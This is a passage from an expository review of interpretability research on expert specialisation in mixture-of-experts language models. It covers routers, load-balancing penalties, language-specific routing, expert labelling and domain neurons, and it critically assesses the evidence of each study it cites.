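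Even so, tasks from different domains share far more neurons than chance would predict, though removing them does little damage. Two tasks from different domains had 3.0% of their combined neurons in common on average, compared with 12.9% for tasks from the same domain. In a model with 2 million neurons, each task would have 2,000 selected neurons. These percentages would then mean about 120 and 460 shared neurons, whereas two random sets of that size would share about two.

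### Groups inside dense models

These studies first chose a function and then collected its neurons from throughout the model. In *Emergent Modularity in Pre-trained Transformers*, Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2023) instead started by dividing the neurons of T5, a dense language model from Google, into groups according to how the neurons were related, without changing any weights. They then checked whether neurons with similar functions were in the same group.

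The researchers tested 576 small functions, such as telling two senses of a word apart, recognising true statements of a certain type, or judging whether a film review is positive. For each function, they took the 1% of neurons in a layer whose activations best predicted the answer, and looked for groups that contained more of these neurons than expected by chance.

| Type of function | Groups with a significant excess | The same, with neurons grouped at random |
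|---|---|---|
| Word meaning | 33.8% | 25.2% |
| Factual knowledge | 21.4% | 6.1% |
| Language tasks | 12.0% | 0.7% |

The high figure for word meaning in random groups suggests that the statistical test can mislead, because it assumes that the small functions are independent. If one neuron helps to distinguish many pairs of senses, any group that contains it will look specialised. The differences for facts and tasks are more convincing. Some neurons also served functions of more than one type.

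Zhang and colleagues then added random noise to the groups that best predicted the answers to four language tasks. Disturbing 10% of the groups in the last four layers, or about 3% of the whole model, lowered average accuracy by nearly 30 points, to about the level of guessing. Disturbing random neurons lowered it less. When the noise affected more than 6% of these layers, disturbing whole groups also lowered accuracy more than disturbing the same number of neurons chosen for their individual scores, so neurons within a group seem to work together.

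This shows that the groups are important, but not that each has a separate function. Accuracy fell on five other tasks too, and the experiment did not identify any ability that survived. Unlike AlexNet's branches, the groups in T5 are not separated by the model's wiring. Zhang and colleagues drew the boundaries after training, using relations between the neurons, so it is less surprising that neurons with similar functions ended up in the same group.

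They also followed T5 through training. The ranking of the groups by how well they predicted each function had largely settled after about 15% of the training steps, while the ranking of individual neurons took about 75%. Random groups of the same size also settled later than the real ones, so the difference isn't only due to averaging over many neurons. Training therefore seems to fix roughly which neurons will work together long before it fixes what each of them does.

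## Which tokens each expert receives

Zhang and colleagues divided T5's neurons into groups after training. A mixture-of-experts model is divided into experts before training, and its router's choices show which experts processed each token. Like AlexNet's two branches, the experts in a layer have the same design and work separately until the layer adds up their outputs. But both of AlexNet's branches processed every image, whereas an expert processes only the tokens that the router sends it, so experts can differ in which tokens they receive as well as in how they process them.

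### How the router chooses

Current models mostly use some version of the router that Shazeer, Mirhoseini and colleagues (2017) described in *Outrageously Large Neural Networks*. For each expert *i*, the router has a learned list of weights, *w*<sub>i</sub>, with one weight for every entry of the running vector *x*. It multiplies the corresponding entries and adds the products to get the expert's score:

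*s*<sub>i</sub> = *w*<sub>i</sub> · *x*

It then keeps the *k* experts with the highest scores and turns those scores into positive shares that add up to 1:

*g*<sub>i</sub> = exp(*s*<sub>i</sub>) / (sum of exp(*s*<sub>j</sub>) over the selected experts *j*)

The other experts have a share of zero and do not run. If *E*<sub>i</sub>(*x*) is the output of expert *i*, the layer's output is:

*y* = sum of *g*<sub>i</sub>*E*<sub>i</sub>(*x*) over the selected experts *i*

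Here is an invented token with the running vector (2, 1), in a layer that selects two of its four experts.

| Expert | Router weights | Score | Share | Expert's output | Share × output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.5, 1) | 2 | 0.73 | (1, 0) | (0.73, 0) |
| 2 | (1, −1) | 1 | 0.27 | (0, 2) | (0, 0.54) |
| 3 | (−0.5, 1) | 0 | 0 | not run | none |
| 4 | (0, −1) | −1 | 0 | not run | none |

The layer adds (0.73, 0.54) to the running vector. Some models calculate the shares from all four scores before dropping the lowest two. In those models, the same two experts process the token, but with shares of 0.64 and 0.24.

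### Why the load has to be balanced

Gradient descent trains the router and the experts together, and each expert learns only from the tokens it receives. Shazeer and colleagues found that the router tended to settle on the same few experts. Those experts learned faster, so the router selected them even more. Voss and colleagues proposed a similar feedback loop for AlexNet's branches, but the router's loop leaves most experts with few tokens instead of dividing the work among them.

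The remedy was to add a penalty to the loss:

penalty = *c* × (standard deviation of the experts' totals / average total)²

An expert's total is the sum of its shares over all the tokens in a batch, and *c* sets the strength of the penalty. An expert can reach the same total with a few large shares or many small ones, so a second penalty evens out the number of tokens each expert receives.

Shazeer and colleagues tested this on a language model with 256 experts, four of which processed each word. Without the penalties, the busiest expert processed about 28% of the words, 17.8 times the average of 1.6%. With both penalties at a strength of 0.1, the busiest expert had 1.14 times the average load. The model's perplexity, which is lower when it predicts the next word better, fell from 39.8 to 35.6. Penalties a tenth as strong worked almost as well.

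Giving each expert an equal load can conflict with dividing tokens by subject. If a layer has one expert each for maths, law, code and fiction, and sends every token to the expert for its subject, the loads are equal only when each subject has the same number of tokens.

| Batch of 1,000 tokens | Tokens per expert | Penalty if *c* = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 250 from each subject | 250, 250, 250, 250 | 0 |
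| Maths only | 1,000, 0, 0, 0 | 3 |

The penalty does not affect this division when a batch mixes subjects, but when a batch contains only maths, it pushes the router to spread the maths over all four experts. Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde (2026) make this argument in *RouterInterp*, pointing out that a single text mostly stays on one subject, so a small batch contains few subjects. The argument is weaker for large batches. OLMoE, an open model from 2024, was trained on batches of 4 million tokens, which would normally cover many subjects.

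Xi Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick (2026) give a mathematical version in *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs*. They treat each running vector in a batch as the sum of a shared part *μ* and a part that differs from token to token. In a simplified model, they prove that balancing the load makes the router give every expert nearly the same score for *μ*, so *μ* has almost no influence on the choice of expert. If a batch is all maths, *μ* could include whatever marks a text as maths, and the router would learn not to use it.

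In gpt-oss-20b, an open OpenAI model trained with a balancing penalty, the router suppressed the shared direction in deep layers. The router in Trinity-Mini, whose developers balanced the load without a penalty, did not. The two models also differ in how gradient descent updated their weights, so the penalty may not be the only cause.

### Early findings

Shazeer and colleagues looked for specialisation in an English–French translation model with 2,048 experts in its encoder. For a given expert, they ranked the words in a training batch by the share the router gave that expert, then printed the top words with their neighbours. One expert's list was about research and innovation, and another's was about speed, with words such as "rapidly" and "swiftly". A third expert received the word "a" in phrases such as "plays a central". The researchers concluded that experts become highly specialised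 by grammar and meaning.

The lists cover three experts and include only the words with the largest shares. They don't show what else each expert receives, just as the photographs that most activate an image unit don't show what else activates it. The specialities are also much narrower than a subject such as law or medicine.

Image classifiers can have experts too. V-MoE (2021), a vision transformer, is the closest counterpart to AlexNet, because both process photographs and divide a layer among parts of the same design. V-MoE's router can send different patches of a picture to different experts, whereas AlexNet's wiring gave both branches the whole picture. In *Mixture of Experts for Low-Resource LLMs*, Bar Joseph, Arvatz and colleagues (2026) credit the V-MoE work with showing that entropy is a useful measure of how a model uses its experts. Entropy is low when a few experts receive most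 of the input.

Researchers counted which tokens went to each expert in ST-MoE, a language model from 2022. According to Lasy and colleagues, the degree of specialisation they found varied dramatically, which made the routing hard to interpret.

*Mixtral of Experts* (2024) tested whether experts specialise by subject. The researchers ran texts from The Pile, a large collection of documents sorted by source, through Mixtral and recorded the share of tokens that each expert received in the first, middle and last layers. To their surprise, the shares were very similar for scientific papers, biology abstracts and philosophy articles. The only exception was a set of maths problems, for which the shares differed slightly. Routing was not random, though, because neighbouring tokens often went to the same expert.

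Equal totals rule out an expert in maths or philosophy, but not other kinds of specialisation. If one expert received all the verbs and another all the punctuation, each would still receive about as many tokens from biology as from philosophy.

Two other models from 2024 gave different results. In OpenMoE, routing followed the identity of the token, mostly regardless of context. *Multilingual Routing in Mixture-of-Experts* (Bandarkar, Yang and colleagues, 2025) cites this as evidence that the assignment of tokens to experts is fixed early in training. OLMoE's developers reported that texts from different domains used markedly different sets of experts. OLMoE has 64 experts per layer and selects eight, while Mixtral has eight and selects two.

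Xi Wang and colleagues suggest that Mixtral's experts may have started as copies of the feed-forward layers of a trained dense model. This would explain the lack of specialisation, because copies have no initial differences for training to amplify. They did not test this idea. Having fewer experts could also matter, since each one handles a larger share of the text.

Studies also disagree about the same model. Lasy and colleagues report that experts in OLMoE and gpt-oss-20b received tokens from each part of The Pile roughly in proportion to that part's size. The contrast between "markedly different" and "roughly in proportion" may partly reflect different collections of text and different standards for what counts as a large difference.

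### The same experts in every subject

Yan Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Illusion of Specialization* that a small "standing committee" of experts handles most of the processing in every subject. They studied OLMoE, Alibaba's Qwen3-30B-A3B and DeepSeek-V2-Lite. They left out DeepSeek-V2-Lite's two shared experts, which process every token.

The test questions came from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam with 57 subjects, which the researchers combined into nine groups, such as physics, humanities, and business and law. They averaged the router's share for each expert over the questions in each group and listed the experts with the largest averages. They compared the lists for every pair of groups by Jaccard similarity, which is the number of experts on both lists divided by the number on at least one.

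| Model | Experts per layer | Length of each list | Average Jaccard similarity | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMoE | 64 | 8 | 0.87 | 0.80 |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 64 | 6 | 0.87 | 0.71 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 128 | 8 | 0.87 | 0.53 |

For lists of eight, 0.87 means that about 7.4 experts appear on both lists. Two random lists of eight from 64 experts would share one on average.

An expert in the committee had to be on the list for more than 80% of the subject groups, and its rank had to be high on average and stable. Each layer's committee had one to five members. In one layer of DeepSeek-V2-Lite, four experts together received 70.5% of the total share.

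### Is the committee a product of the last token?

The researchers recorded routing only at the last token of each question, which probably explains part of the overlap. Multiple-choice prompts usually end the same way whatever the subject, and at that point the model is about to answer with a single letter. Bandarkar and colleagues considered using the last token in their study but averaged over all tokens instead, because routing depends strongly on a token's type, part of speech and position.

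Load balancing is another reason for doubt. Developers generally train these models to spread tokens evenly, which would give each of 64 experts a share of about 1.6%. The four committee members in that DeepSeek layer averaged about 18% each. Such a concentration is hard to reconcile with balanced training if it holds for all tokens, but not if it holds mainly for tokens at the end of an exam question.

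Yan Wang and colleagues repeated part of the analysis with DeepSeek-V2-Lite on 1,000 web texts, which have no common ending. Committees of one to four experts appeared again and received between 12% and 66% of the total share, so the concentration does not depend on the exam format. However, the four groups in this test were made up of languages, not subjects, and they did not report the Jaccard similarity.

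The committees in the two tests also had mostly different members. In the 14 layers that can be compared from the published lists, only eight of the 28 places on the web-text committees went to experts that were also on the exam committee for the same layer. Chance would give about one, so there is some continuity, but membership depends partly on the kind of text. Recording every token of the same exam questions would show how much of the 0.87 comes from the last token.

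A separate analysis of individual tokens found that common words such as "the" and question words such as "what" reliably went to committee members, while technical terms did not reliably go to any expert. Yan Wang and colleagues conclude that the committee handles grammar and reasoning and that other experts handle specialist knowledge. However, a word had to activate the same expert in at least three of the nine subject groups to count as reliable. This makes the result more likely, because "the" occurs in all nine groups and many chemical symbols will rarely occur outside chemistry.

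Yan Wang and colleagues also blocked committee members in DeepSeek-V2-Lite, one layer at a time. In the three layers they highlight, the share of correct answers fell from 39% to between 3% and 12%, and the share of questions without an answer rose from 3% to between 36% and 38%. The model clearly depends on these experts, but blocking equally busy experts outside the committee would probably also do great damage, and the researchers acknowledge that they did not make this comparison. In the worst case, fewer than 5% of the answers given were correct, although guessing among four options would get 25% right, so the damaged model may often have failed to produce a usable answer.

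### Similar vectors go to similar experts

Xi Wang and colleagues tried to explain routing patterns by examining the running vectors, which most papers call hidden states. A router's scores are weighted sums of the vector's entries, so a small change in the vector can change the scores only slightly. In the invented example, moving the vector from (2, 1) to (2.1, 0.9) changes the scores from 2, 1, 0 and −1 to 1.95, 1.2, −0.15 and −0.9, and the router still selects the same experts.

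To state the limit exactly, let *P* be the table of router weights, with one row for each expert, and let *h*<sub>i</sub> and *h*<sub>j</sub> be the vectors of two tokens. Let Π be an operation that keeps only the main directions in which the vectors vary, and let *I* be the operation that leaves a vector unchanged. Then:

‖*Ph*<sub>i</sub> − *Ph*<sub>j</sub>‖ ≤ ‖*P*Π‖ × ‖Π(*h*<sub>i</sub> − *h*<sub>j</sub>)‖ + ‖*P*(*I* − Π)(*h*<sub>i</sub> − *h*<sub>j</sub>)‖

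The left side is the distance between the two tokens' scores. On the right, the first factor is the most the router can stretch a difference in the main directions, and the second is the distance between the vectors in those directions. The last term covers all other directions and is small if the vectors vary little in them. Two tokens with similar vectors must therefore have similar scores. They usually go to the same experts, unless two experts were nearly tied for the last selected spot.

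Two very different vectors can also have similar scores if they differ in directions that the router ignores. There are many such directions when a vector has thousands of entries and there are only 32 or 64 experts. In five models, Xi Wang and colleagues found that similar vectors always had similar scores, and that different vectors sometimes did too. These results support the claim in the paper's summary that similarity of vectors is "sufficient" for similar expert use, but not the claim that it is also "necessary".

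Where texts from different domains tend to use different experts, the bound explains why, since their vectors differ. It gives weaker support to the paper's further claim that specialisation comes from the vectors and not from the router. Shazeer and colleagues note that gradients also flow back through the router to its inputs. Training can therefore change the vectors to suit the router, as well as the other way round.

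If vectors determine routing, context should matter more in later layers, after attention has mixed in information from other tokens. Xi Wang and colleagues compared the word "apple" in everyday text and in code, and a six-token sentence in everyday and medical text. In gpt-oss-20b, the experts chosen in each pair of contexts overlapped heavily in the first layer and less in later ones. Routing in OpenMoE, by contrast, was context-free. Xi Wang and colleagues attribute this to insufficient training, but that is a guess, and their own evidence that context affects routing is a few examples from one model.

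One study took solutions written by 60 language models to 30 competition maths problems, and recorded which experts processed them in three mixture-of-experts models. For each solution, it listed the busiest experts that together handled 80% of the tokens, then compared the lists by Jaccard similarity. In its best-known result, solutions to the same problem by different language models had a similarity of about 0.6, no higher than solutions to different problems by the same language model. Repeated solutions by one language model to one problem had a much higher similarity.

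The 60% figure shows that the way a solution is written affects routing about as much as the problem it solves. For lists of equal length, a similarity of 0.6 means that three quarters of the experts on each list are also on the other. The figure doesn't compare experts between models, which would make little sense because their numbering is arbitrary. All the texts were maths, so the result doesn't rule out differences between subjects.

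Routing can also change when a model switches from reading to writing. In the last layers of gpt-oss-20b, an exam question and a passage about the history of Wimbledon used nearly the same experts until the model began to answer the question. Xi Wang and colleagues suspect that this overlap occurs because the model's answers always open with the same few tokens, so its vectors become similar as it prepares to write them. A model without this kind of structured answer did not show a comparable overlap. If they are right, exam questions that all call for a single letter could have a similar effect, which is another reason to be careful with records from the last token.

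### Routing by language

Routing depends much more clearly on language than on subject. Bandarkar and colleagues ran translations of the same sentences through Qwen3-30B-A3B, gpt-oss-20b, OLMoE and Microsoft's Phi-3.5-MoE. They averaged the router's shares over all the tokens in each sentence and measured how far this average was from that of the English version. The distance was large in the first and last layers and small in the middle ones. The pattern was less regular in OLMoE, which was trained mainly on English, but still appeared for French and Chinese.

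Tang and colleagues found that language-specific neurons in a dense model are also concentrated in the first few and last few layers, which makes it less likely that routing creates the pattern. Much of the difference in early layers is unsurprising, because languages use different tokens, and related languages or those with the same script share more of them.

The more a language's routing in the middle layers resembled that of English, the better the model scored on reading comprehension in that language. The correlation between routing distance from English and comprehension scores was between −0.80 and −0.95 in OLMoE but only −0.40 to −0.60 in gpt-oss-20b. For subjects, the pattern by depth was reversed and weaker, with the routing of medical and mathematical texts differing most from that of general text in the middle layers.

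Bandarkar and colleagues also listed the experts that were active much more often for another language than for general English text, and those active much more often for maths or medicine. No expert was on both lists. They call this a striking separation of language from other skills, but two lists this short could easily have no expert in common by chance. To improve Qwen3's maths, for instance, the researchers used 22 of the 3,584 experts in its middle layers.

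Their intervention is more informative. They raised the router's scores for experts that were especially active on English maths problems, then gave the model the same kind of problem in ten other languages. Average accuracy rose by 1.4 to 2.6 points in the three models tested. Raising the scores outside the middle layers made performance worse.

Chen, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Multilingualism in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs*, tested whether a model needs the experts it uses most for a given language. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, they called an expert exclusive to a language if that language accounted for most of the expert's use. They then stopped the router from choosing the experts exclusive to one language and gave the model maths problems in that language.

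| Language | Accuracy, nothing blocked | Early layers blocked | Late layers blocked | Answers in the right language, nothing blocked | The same, late layers blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swahili | 54.8% | 6.8% | 20.4% | 90.8% | 85.6% |
| Bengali | 84.8% | 53.6% | 72.4% | 97.6% | 24.8% |
| German | 88.8% | 85.6% | 90.4% | 86.0% | 12.4% |
| French | 86.4% | 87.2% | 88.0% | 88.0% | 3.6% |

The model often misunderstood the question when its early experts for Swahili or Bengali were blocked. When the late experts for French or German were blocked, it still solved the problems but seldom kept to the right language. Blocking another language's experts had little effect in either case. These results come close to a double dissociation and are much better evidence of specialisation than the routing records alone.

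Blocking exclusive experts in the middle layers lowered average accuracy by only 0.9 points. Chen and colleagues take this as proof that the middle layers do not depend on language, but those layers also have the fewest exclusive experts, so the test blocked fewer experts there.

Bar Joseph and colleagues found a less useful kind of specialisation in the last layers of two models, where Hebrew text was concentrated on a narrow set of experts while English was spread more evenly. Japanese gave a similar result. Further training on a mixture of Hebrew and English reduced the concentration, which suggests that it came from a shortage of Hebrew in the original training data rather than from the language itself.

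### The search for a maths expert

Do, Le and Tran (2026) give a positive answer to the question in their title, *Do Domain-specific Experts exist in MoE-based LLMs?* They first estimated how much each token in a set of maths questions influenced the model's loss and marked the most influential tokens as important. They then scored each expert:

score = share of maths tokens it receives × (share of those that are important − share that are not)

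If an expert receives 20% of the tokens, and 70% of those are important, its score is 0.2 × (0.7 − 0.3) = 0.08. Tripling the router weight of each model's highest-scoring expert raised accuracy on a sample of maths questions in all ten models tested, by between 3% and 45%.

The score does not compare maths with other subjects, so an expert that receives important tokens in every subject could rank first. Do and colleagues also report no results for strengthening a random expert, or one chosen with biology questions. Without such a control, the gains show that the original routing could be improved, but not that the chosen expert specialises in maths.

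A test with biology questions adds to the doubt. The unmodified gpt-oss-20b had an accuracy of 76.4%. This fell to 73.6% when Do and colleagues strengthened the top five "biology experts" and to 73.3% with the top ten, then rose to 78.7% with the top 20. When they instead multiplied the router weights of those 20 by 0.1, which should normally make the model use them less, accuracy was 77.0%. We would expect it to fall below 76.4% if the model relied on these experts for biology.

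### What a routing record leaves out

Both branches of AlexNet received every image, so a routing record would show no specialisation. Only by examining their weights can we see that one branch was largely insensitive to colour. Similarly, an expert that receives tokens from every subject may still do something specific with them.

A record of which tokens each expert receives can also suggest specialisation where there is none. Suppose a router sends all maths to expert 1 and all law to expert 2, but the two experts have identical weights. The record would show a perfect division by subject, even though swapping the experts would not change the model's output. The record also doesn't show the size of an expert's output, which Herbst and colleagues noted can be close to zero.

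A reliable pattern does not explain why certain tokens go to the same expert. According to Lasy and colleagues, the tokens may have similar content, or they may need similar processing despite having little in common. To tell which is the case, researchers have to examine what the expert does to the tokens.

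## What the experts compute

Three studies from 2026 examined what experts do with the tokens they receive, as well as which tokens the router sends them. Herbst and colleagues argue that each expert does a narrow task, such as closing brackets in LaTeX, a language for typesetting formulas. Lasy and colleagues argue that each expert handles a collection of unrelated features. In *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries*, Zhou, Zheng and colleagues argue that neurons specialise by domain, but that most experts contain neurons for several domains.

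### Are neurons in experts easier to interpret?

Herbst and colleagues first compared neurons inside the experts of mixture-of-experts models with neurons in dense models. They applied sparse probing to six models of each type, using 58 concepts: 16 parts of speech, 12 elements of LaTeX, 20 elements of computer code and ten simple properties of text, such as containing a digit. For each concept, they trained probes on every layer of the dense models and every expert, then reported the best result.

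Probes that used a single neuron from the best expert often had a nearly perfect F1, while single-neuron probes of dense models did much worse. The gap narrowed as the probes used more neurons. OLMoE also beat OLMo-7B, a dense model from the same family that uses about seven times as many weights for each token. Among the mixture-of-experts models, those that select a smaller fraction of their experts did better. Qwen3-30B-A3B, which selects about 6%, had clearer neurons than Mixtral, which selects 25%.

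Choosing the best result favours the mixture-of-experts models, because they have many more candidates. OLMoE has 1,024 experts, whereas OLMo-7B has 32 layers. The scores for experts are also noisier, because each probe used only the tokens routed to its expert, which in OLMoE is about an eighth of the 5,000 samples for a concept. That leaves roughly 156 tokens for testing, compared with 1,250 for a dense layer. If every probe in both models had a true accuracy of 90%, the best of 1,024 expert probes would score about 97% by chance, and the best of 32 dense probes about 92%. Herbst and colleagues describe only a training set and a test set, so they apparently chose the best probe by the same test score that they report.

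Using only routed tokens can also unbalance the positive and negative examples. Half of the original samples for "verb" are verbs, but an expert that specialises in verbs receives few other words. If 95% of its tokens are verbs, a probe that always predicts "verb" has an F1 of 0.97, compared with 0.67 on the original samples. The study mentions no step that restores the balance.

An expert's neuron also has an easier task, because it is scored only on the tokens routed to its expert, while the dense neurons were scored on the full sample. Suppose an expert receives a fifth of all verbs, and one of its neurons detects all of them with no false positives. Its F1 is 1 on the routed tokens, but over all tokens its recall would be 20% and its F1 would be 0.33.

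A neuron in an expert never processes tokens routed to other experts, so if the router keeps unrelated text away, the neuron is easier to interpret in use. But we can't conclude that sparse routing made training produce cleaner neurons. The comparison between Mixtral and Qwen3 has the same problem, since there are 256 experts to choose from in Mixtral and 6,144 in Qwen3. A fairer test would choose the best expert on one set of tokens and score it on another, and would give the dense probes the same filtered tokens.

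### Experts with narrow tasks

Herbst and colleagues then labelled whole experts. For each one, they ranked passages of 32 tokens by the largest change the expert made to the running vector, measured as the router's share times the length of the expert's output. They kept the top 40 passages from a sample of 2 million tokens. They gave a language model 20 of these, along with the tokens whose scores the expert raised most, and it wrote a short label. A second model used the label to distinguish ten of the remaining 20 passages from ten in which other experts in the same layer were active.

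Herbst and colleagues labelled every expert in 14 layers of three models, and most of the labels had an F1 above 0.8. Their clearest example is expert 17 in OLMoE's last layer, whose label had a perfect F1. It receives many kinds of token inside LaTeX formulas, including variables and commands, and raises the scores of closing brackets. Another expert completes terms from role-playing games, such as "Damage Reduction" after the abbreviation "DR". A third works mostly on patents and legal documents, and they accept that it is close to being a domain expert.

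The test passages came from the same top 40 as the passages used to write the label, out of about 62,500 in the sample. The scores therefore describe experts only when they are most active, just as an image unit's precision describes only the photographs that activate it most. An OLMoE expert receives about one token in eight, so the top passages are a tiny part of what it processes.

Some labels failed even on these passages. One expert was labelled as predicting verbs of achievement after words like "can", but the label matched only one of ten test passages, because the expert also promotes ordinary verbs such as "pull" and "call". Another expert was given a label about abbreviations because "i.e." appeared in 11 of the 20 passages, but it also completed "An" to "Answers" and continued file paths.

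To measure how narrow the experts' roles are, Herbst and colleagues sorted OLMoE's vocabulary into clusters of similar tokens, using between 10 and 5,000 clusters. Let *P* be the share of an expert's tokens in each cluster, *Q* the average for the layer, and *M* the average of *P* and *Q*. The specialisation score is:

score = ½ × (sum of *P* log₂(*P*/*M*)) + ½ × (sum of *Q* log₂(*Q*/*M*))

The sums run over the clusters. The score is 0 if the expert matches the layer's average and 1 if the two have no clusters in common. The LaTeX expert's score for the tokens it promotes rose from 0.05 with 10 clusters to 0.35 with 5,000, while its score for the tokens it receives stayed below 0.07. Other experts in late layers also scored much higher on the tokens they promote when there were more clusters. Herbst and colleagues take this as evidence that these experts do narrow tasks rather than represent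 broad domains.

The rise is weaker evidence than it looks, because splitting a cluster can never lower this score. Suppose an expert promotes only "}", while the layer as a whole promotes "}" and ")" equally often. The score is 0 if both brackets are in one cluster and 0.31 if they are in separate clusters. An expert on beekeeping would also score higher with finer clusters. The 5,000 clusters are not exact subdivisions of the ten, but the same tendency applies. The ten broad clusters don't necessarily correspond to subjects either. Herbst and colleagues' example is a cluster of word stems.

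In their last test, Herbst and colleagues checked whether experts contribute to the words that their labels predict. For each of 30 OLMoE experts, a language model used the label to write 20 prompts, each with a trigger word and a target word. In "We need to address the elephant in the room", the trigger is the second "the" and the target is "room". The researchers then ranked all 64 experts in the layer by how much each one's output directly added to the target's score. In most cases, the labelled expert ranked first or among the top eight. The router skipped a given expert 80% of the time on prompts written for other experts.

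OLMoE selects eight of 64 experts for each token, and the rest contribute nothing. Ranking in the top eight therefore shows little more than that the router selected the expert, and only ranking first is strong evidence about its output. The 80% figure is also unremarkable, because an expert would go unselected for 87.5% of tokens if tokens were spread evenly across experts. The test does show that labels help to predict routing on new text. The test didn't remove any experts, so it doesn't show that the model needs the expert to predict the target.

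### Experts with unrelated features

The expert that handled "i.e.", "Answers" and file paths could perform one function, completing short strings, or several unrelated ones. Lasy and colleagues think that experts typically perform several. Their main argument extends superposition from neurons to experts. Text contains far more fine-grained features than a layer has experts, so each expert must handle many of them. Features that rarely occur together can share an expert with little interference, just as the car feature in InceptionV1 could share units with dog features.

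They tested this with sparse autoencoders trained on OLMoE and gpt-oss-20b. To find the features that lead the router to choose an expert, they started from its margin:

margin = expert's score − lowest score that would get it selected

In the earlier example, the router selects two of four experts, whose scores are 2, 1, 0 and −1. Expert 1 has a margin of 2 because the router would still select it with any score above 0. Expert 3 has a margin of −1. Lasy and colleagues used gradients to estimate how much each active feature raised an expert's margin, and favoured features that raised it mainly when the router selected that expert.

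They took the top 20 features for each expert, had a language model label them, and sorted the labels into about 50 clusters by meaning. If an expert served one coherent domain, they argue, all 20 features should fall into one cluster. On average, the features fell into 10.8 clusters in OLMoE's last layer and 11.3 in a late layer of gpt-oss-20b. With 20 random features and 50 clusters of equal size, the expected number is:

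50 × (1 − (49/50)²⁰) ≈ 16.6

The features of one expert are thus more closely related to each other than randomly chosen features are, but they still vary widely. Lasy and colleagues mention one expert that responds to both C preprocessor directives and herbs and spices, and another that responds to both medical conditions and electronic components.

Both 1 and 16.6 are imperfect benchmarks. An expert in medicine could easily have features in several of the 50 clusters, since Lasy and colleagues count anatomy, diseases and medical procedures as separate "micro-domains". Random features would occupy fewer than 16.6 clusters if some clusters are larger than others, so shuffling the features among the experts would give a better estimate of chance. Each feature could appear on only one expert's list, so two experts that both handled medicine would have to divide the medical features between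 them, and other features might fill the remaining places.

The clusters also depend on the wording of the labels. A feature for formulas and a feature for code may fall into different clusters even if the expert performs the same task on both, such as closing brackets. The test is therefore better evidence against specialisation in a single subject than against specialisation in a single task.

If experts have many roles, a description that lists them should predict routing better than a short label. Lasy and colleagues gave a language model examples of up to 45 features per expert, including cases where the feature was active but the router chose other experts, and the model combined these into one description. A second model judged 100 new passages for each expert, 15 of which contained tokens routed to that expert.

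| Basis of the description | F1 on gpt-oss-20b | F1 on OLMoE |
|---|---|---|
| Table of the expert's most frequent tokens | 0.30 | 0.34 |
| Passages with the largest outputs, as in Herbst and colleagues | 0.38 | 0.31 |
| Sparse-autoencoder features | 0.49 | 0.60 |

The lower scores in the second row are not directly comparable with the original study's scores of above 0.8, because the two tests are very different. Herbst and colleagues used ten positive and ten negative passages, so a model that always answered "yes" would have an F1 of 0.67. Lasy and colleagues used 15 positives and 85 negatives, which would give the same model an F1 of only 0.26. The best descriptions for gpt-oss-20b had an average precision of about 0.47 and recall of 0.64, which implies false alarms on about 13% of negatives. With ten passages of each kind, the same error rates would give an F1 of about 0.72. Lasy and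 colleagues also drew positives from ordinary routed tokens instead of the strongest activations, and told the judge to be stricter. In this harder test, 19% of the short labels for OLMoE scored zero because they were too narrow.

The longer descriptions may do better partly because a longer list has more chances to match a passage. Going from 25 to 45 features per expert added about 90 tokens to the description and 0.03 to the score. But adding text does not always help. When the language model saw whole passages without the features, its descriptions caught 81% of positives, but their precision was only 0.30. Even the best descriptions are wrong about half the time when they predict that the router will choose an expert, so much of the routing remains unexplained.

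### Domain neurons in mixed experts

Zhou and colleagues (not the Zhou and colleagues who studied image classifiers) looked inside the experts of six models, including OLMoE and four versions of Qwen. They used nine collections of text covering chat, code, mathematics, medicine and Chinese. All except code came in two formats, ordinary text and multiple-choice questions. For each neuron and collection, they calculated:

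importance = √(sum over tokens of (*g* × *a*)²) × ‖*v*‖

Here *g* is the router's share for the neuron's expert, *a* is the neuron's activation, and ‖*v*‖ is the length of the vector the neuron adds to the expert's output when active. A neuron is important for a domain if its contributions are large, frequent or both. In each layer, the most important 6.25% of neurons were selected for each collection.

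Repeating the selection with different documents of the same type gave 58% to 74% of the same neurons, depending on the model. Between different types of text, the overlap was 15% to 24%. Two random sets would share about 6%.

Routing alone could produce some of this pattern, because a neuron can't contribute to a domain if its expert receives none of that domain's tokens. Zhou and colleagues therefore calculated how much overlap to expect if domains differed only in how many neurons came from each expert, while the ranking of neurons within an expert stayed the same. The expected overlap was 29% to 49%, well above the measured overlap in every model, so different domains must rely on different neurons even inside the experts they share.

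Differences in vocabulary also explain only part of the results. Zhou and colleagues repeated the analysis using only the 6 to 11 kinds of token that occurred in every collection. The overlap between domains rose, so these shared tokens activate some of the same neurons across domains. But the gap between the two types of overlap kept 74% to 91% of its size, which means that the same token also activates different neurons in different contexts.

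Neurons for a domain are concentrated in a minority of experts. Zhou and colleagues took the neurons that they had selected for only one collection and called an expert "enriched" for a domain if it held significantly more of that domain's neurons than expected from its share of all these neurons. On average, 13% to 23% of experts were enriched for a given domain, and together they held 66% to 83% of its exclusive neurons. On new text, these experts also received a larger share of their own domain's tokens than of other domains' tokens, by 4 to 26 percentage points. This supports the domain-specific routing that Zhou and colleagues cite from *What Gets Activated* (Hu, Li and colleagues, 2026). However, an expert enriched for medicine can also contain neurons for code.

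"Domain" is a loose term for these collections. When Zhou and colleagues compared the two formats of the same subject, the overlap averaged only 35% across the selection rates they tried, so some of what looks like specialisation in mathematics may be specialisation in a type of exercise.

In an appendix, the paper tests whether the models need these neurons by removing the top 10% for one domain from every layer. The table gives the results for Qwen3-30B-A3B on four tests.

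| Test | Unmodified | Random 10% removed | 10% most important for the matching domain removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval (code) | 87.2% | 84.1% | 0.0% |
| GSM8K (maths) | 76.4% | 75.7% | 0.0% |
| C-Eval (Chinese, four options) | 83.4% | 80.9% | 26.8% |
| WinoGrande (common sense, two options) | 70.3% | 69.2% | 49.2% |

The last two rows use the neurons selected with multiple-choice questions, and both scores are close to what guessing would give. In all six models, removing the code neurons reduced the scores on both code tests to 0.4% or less.

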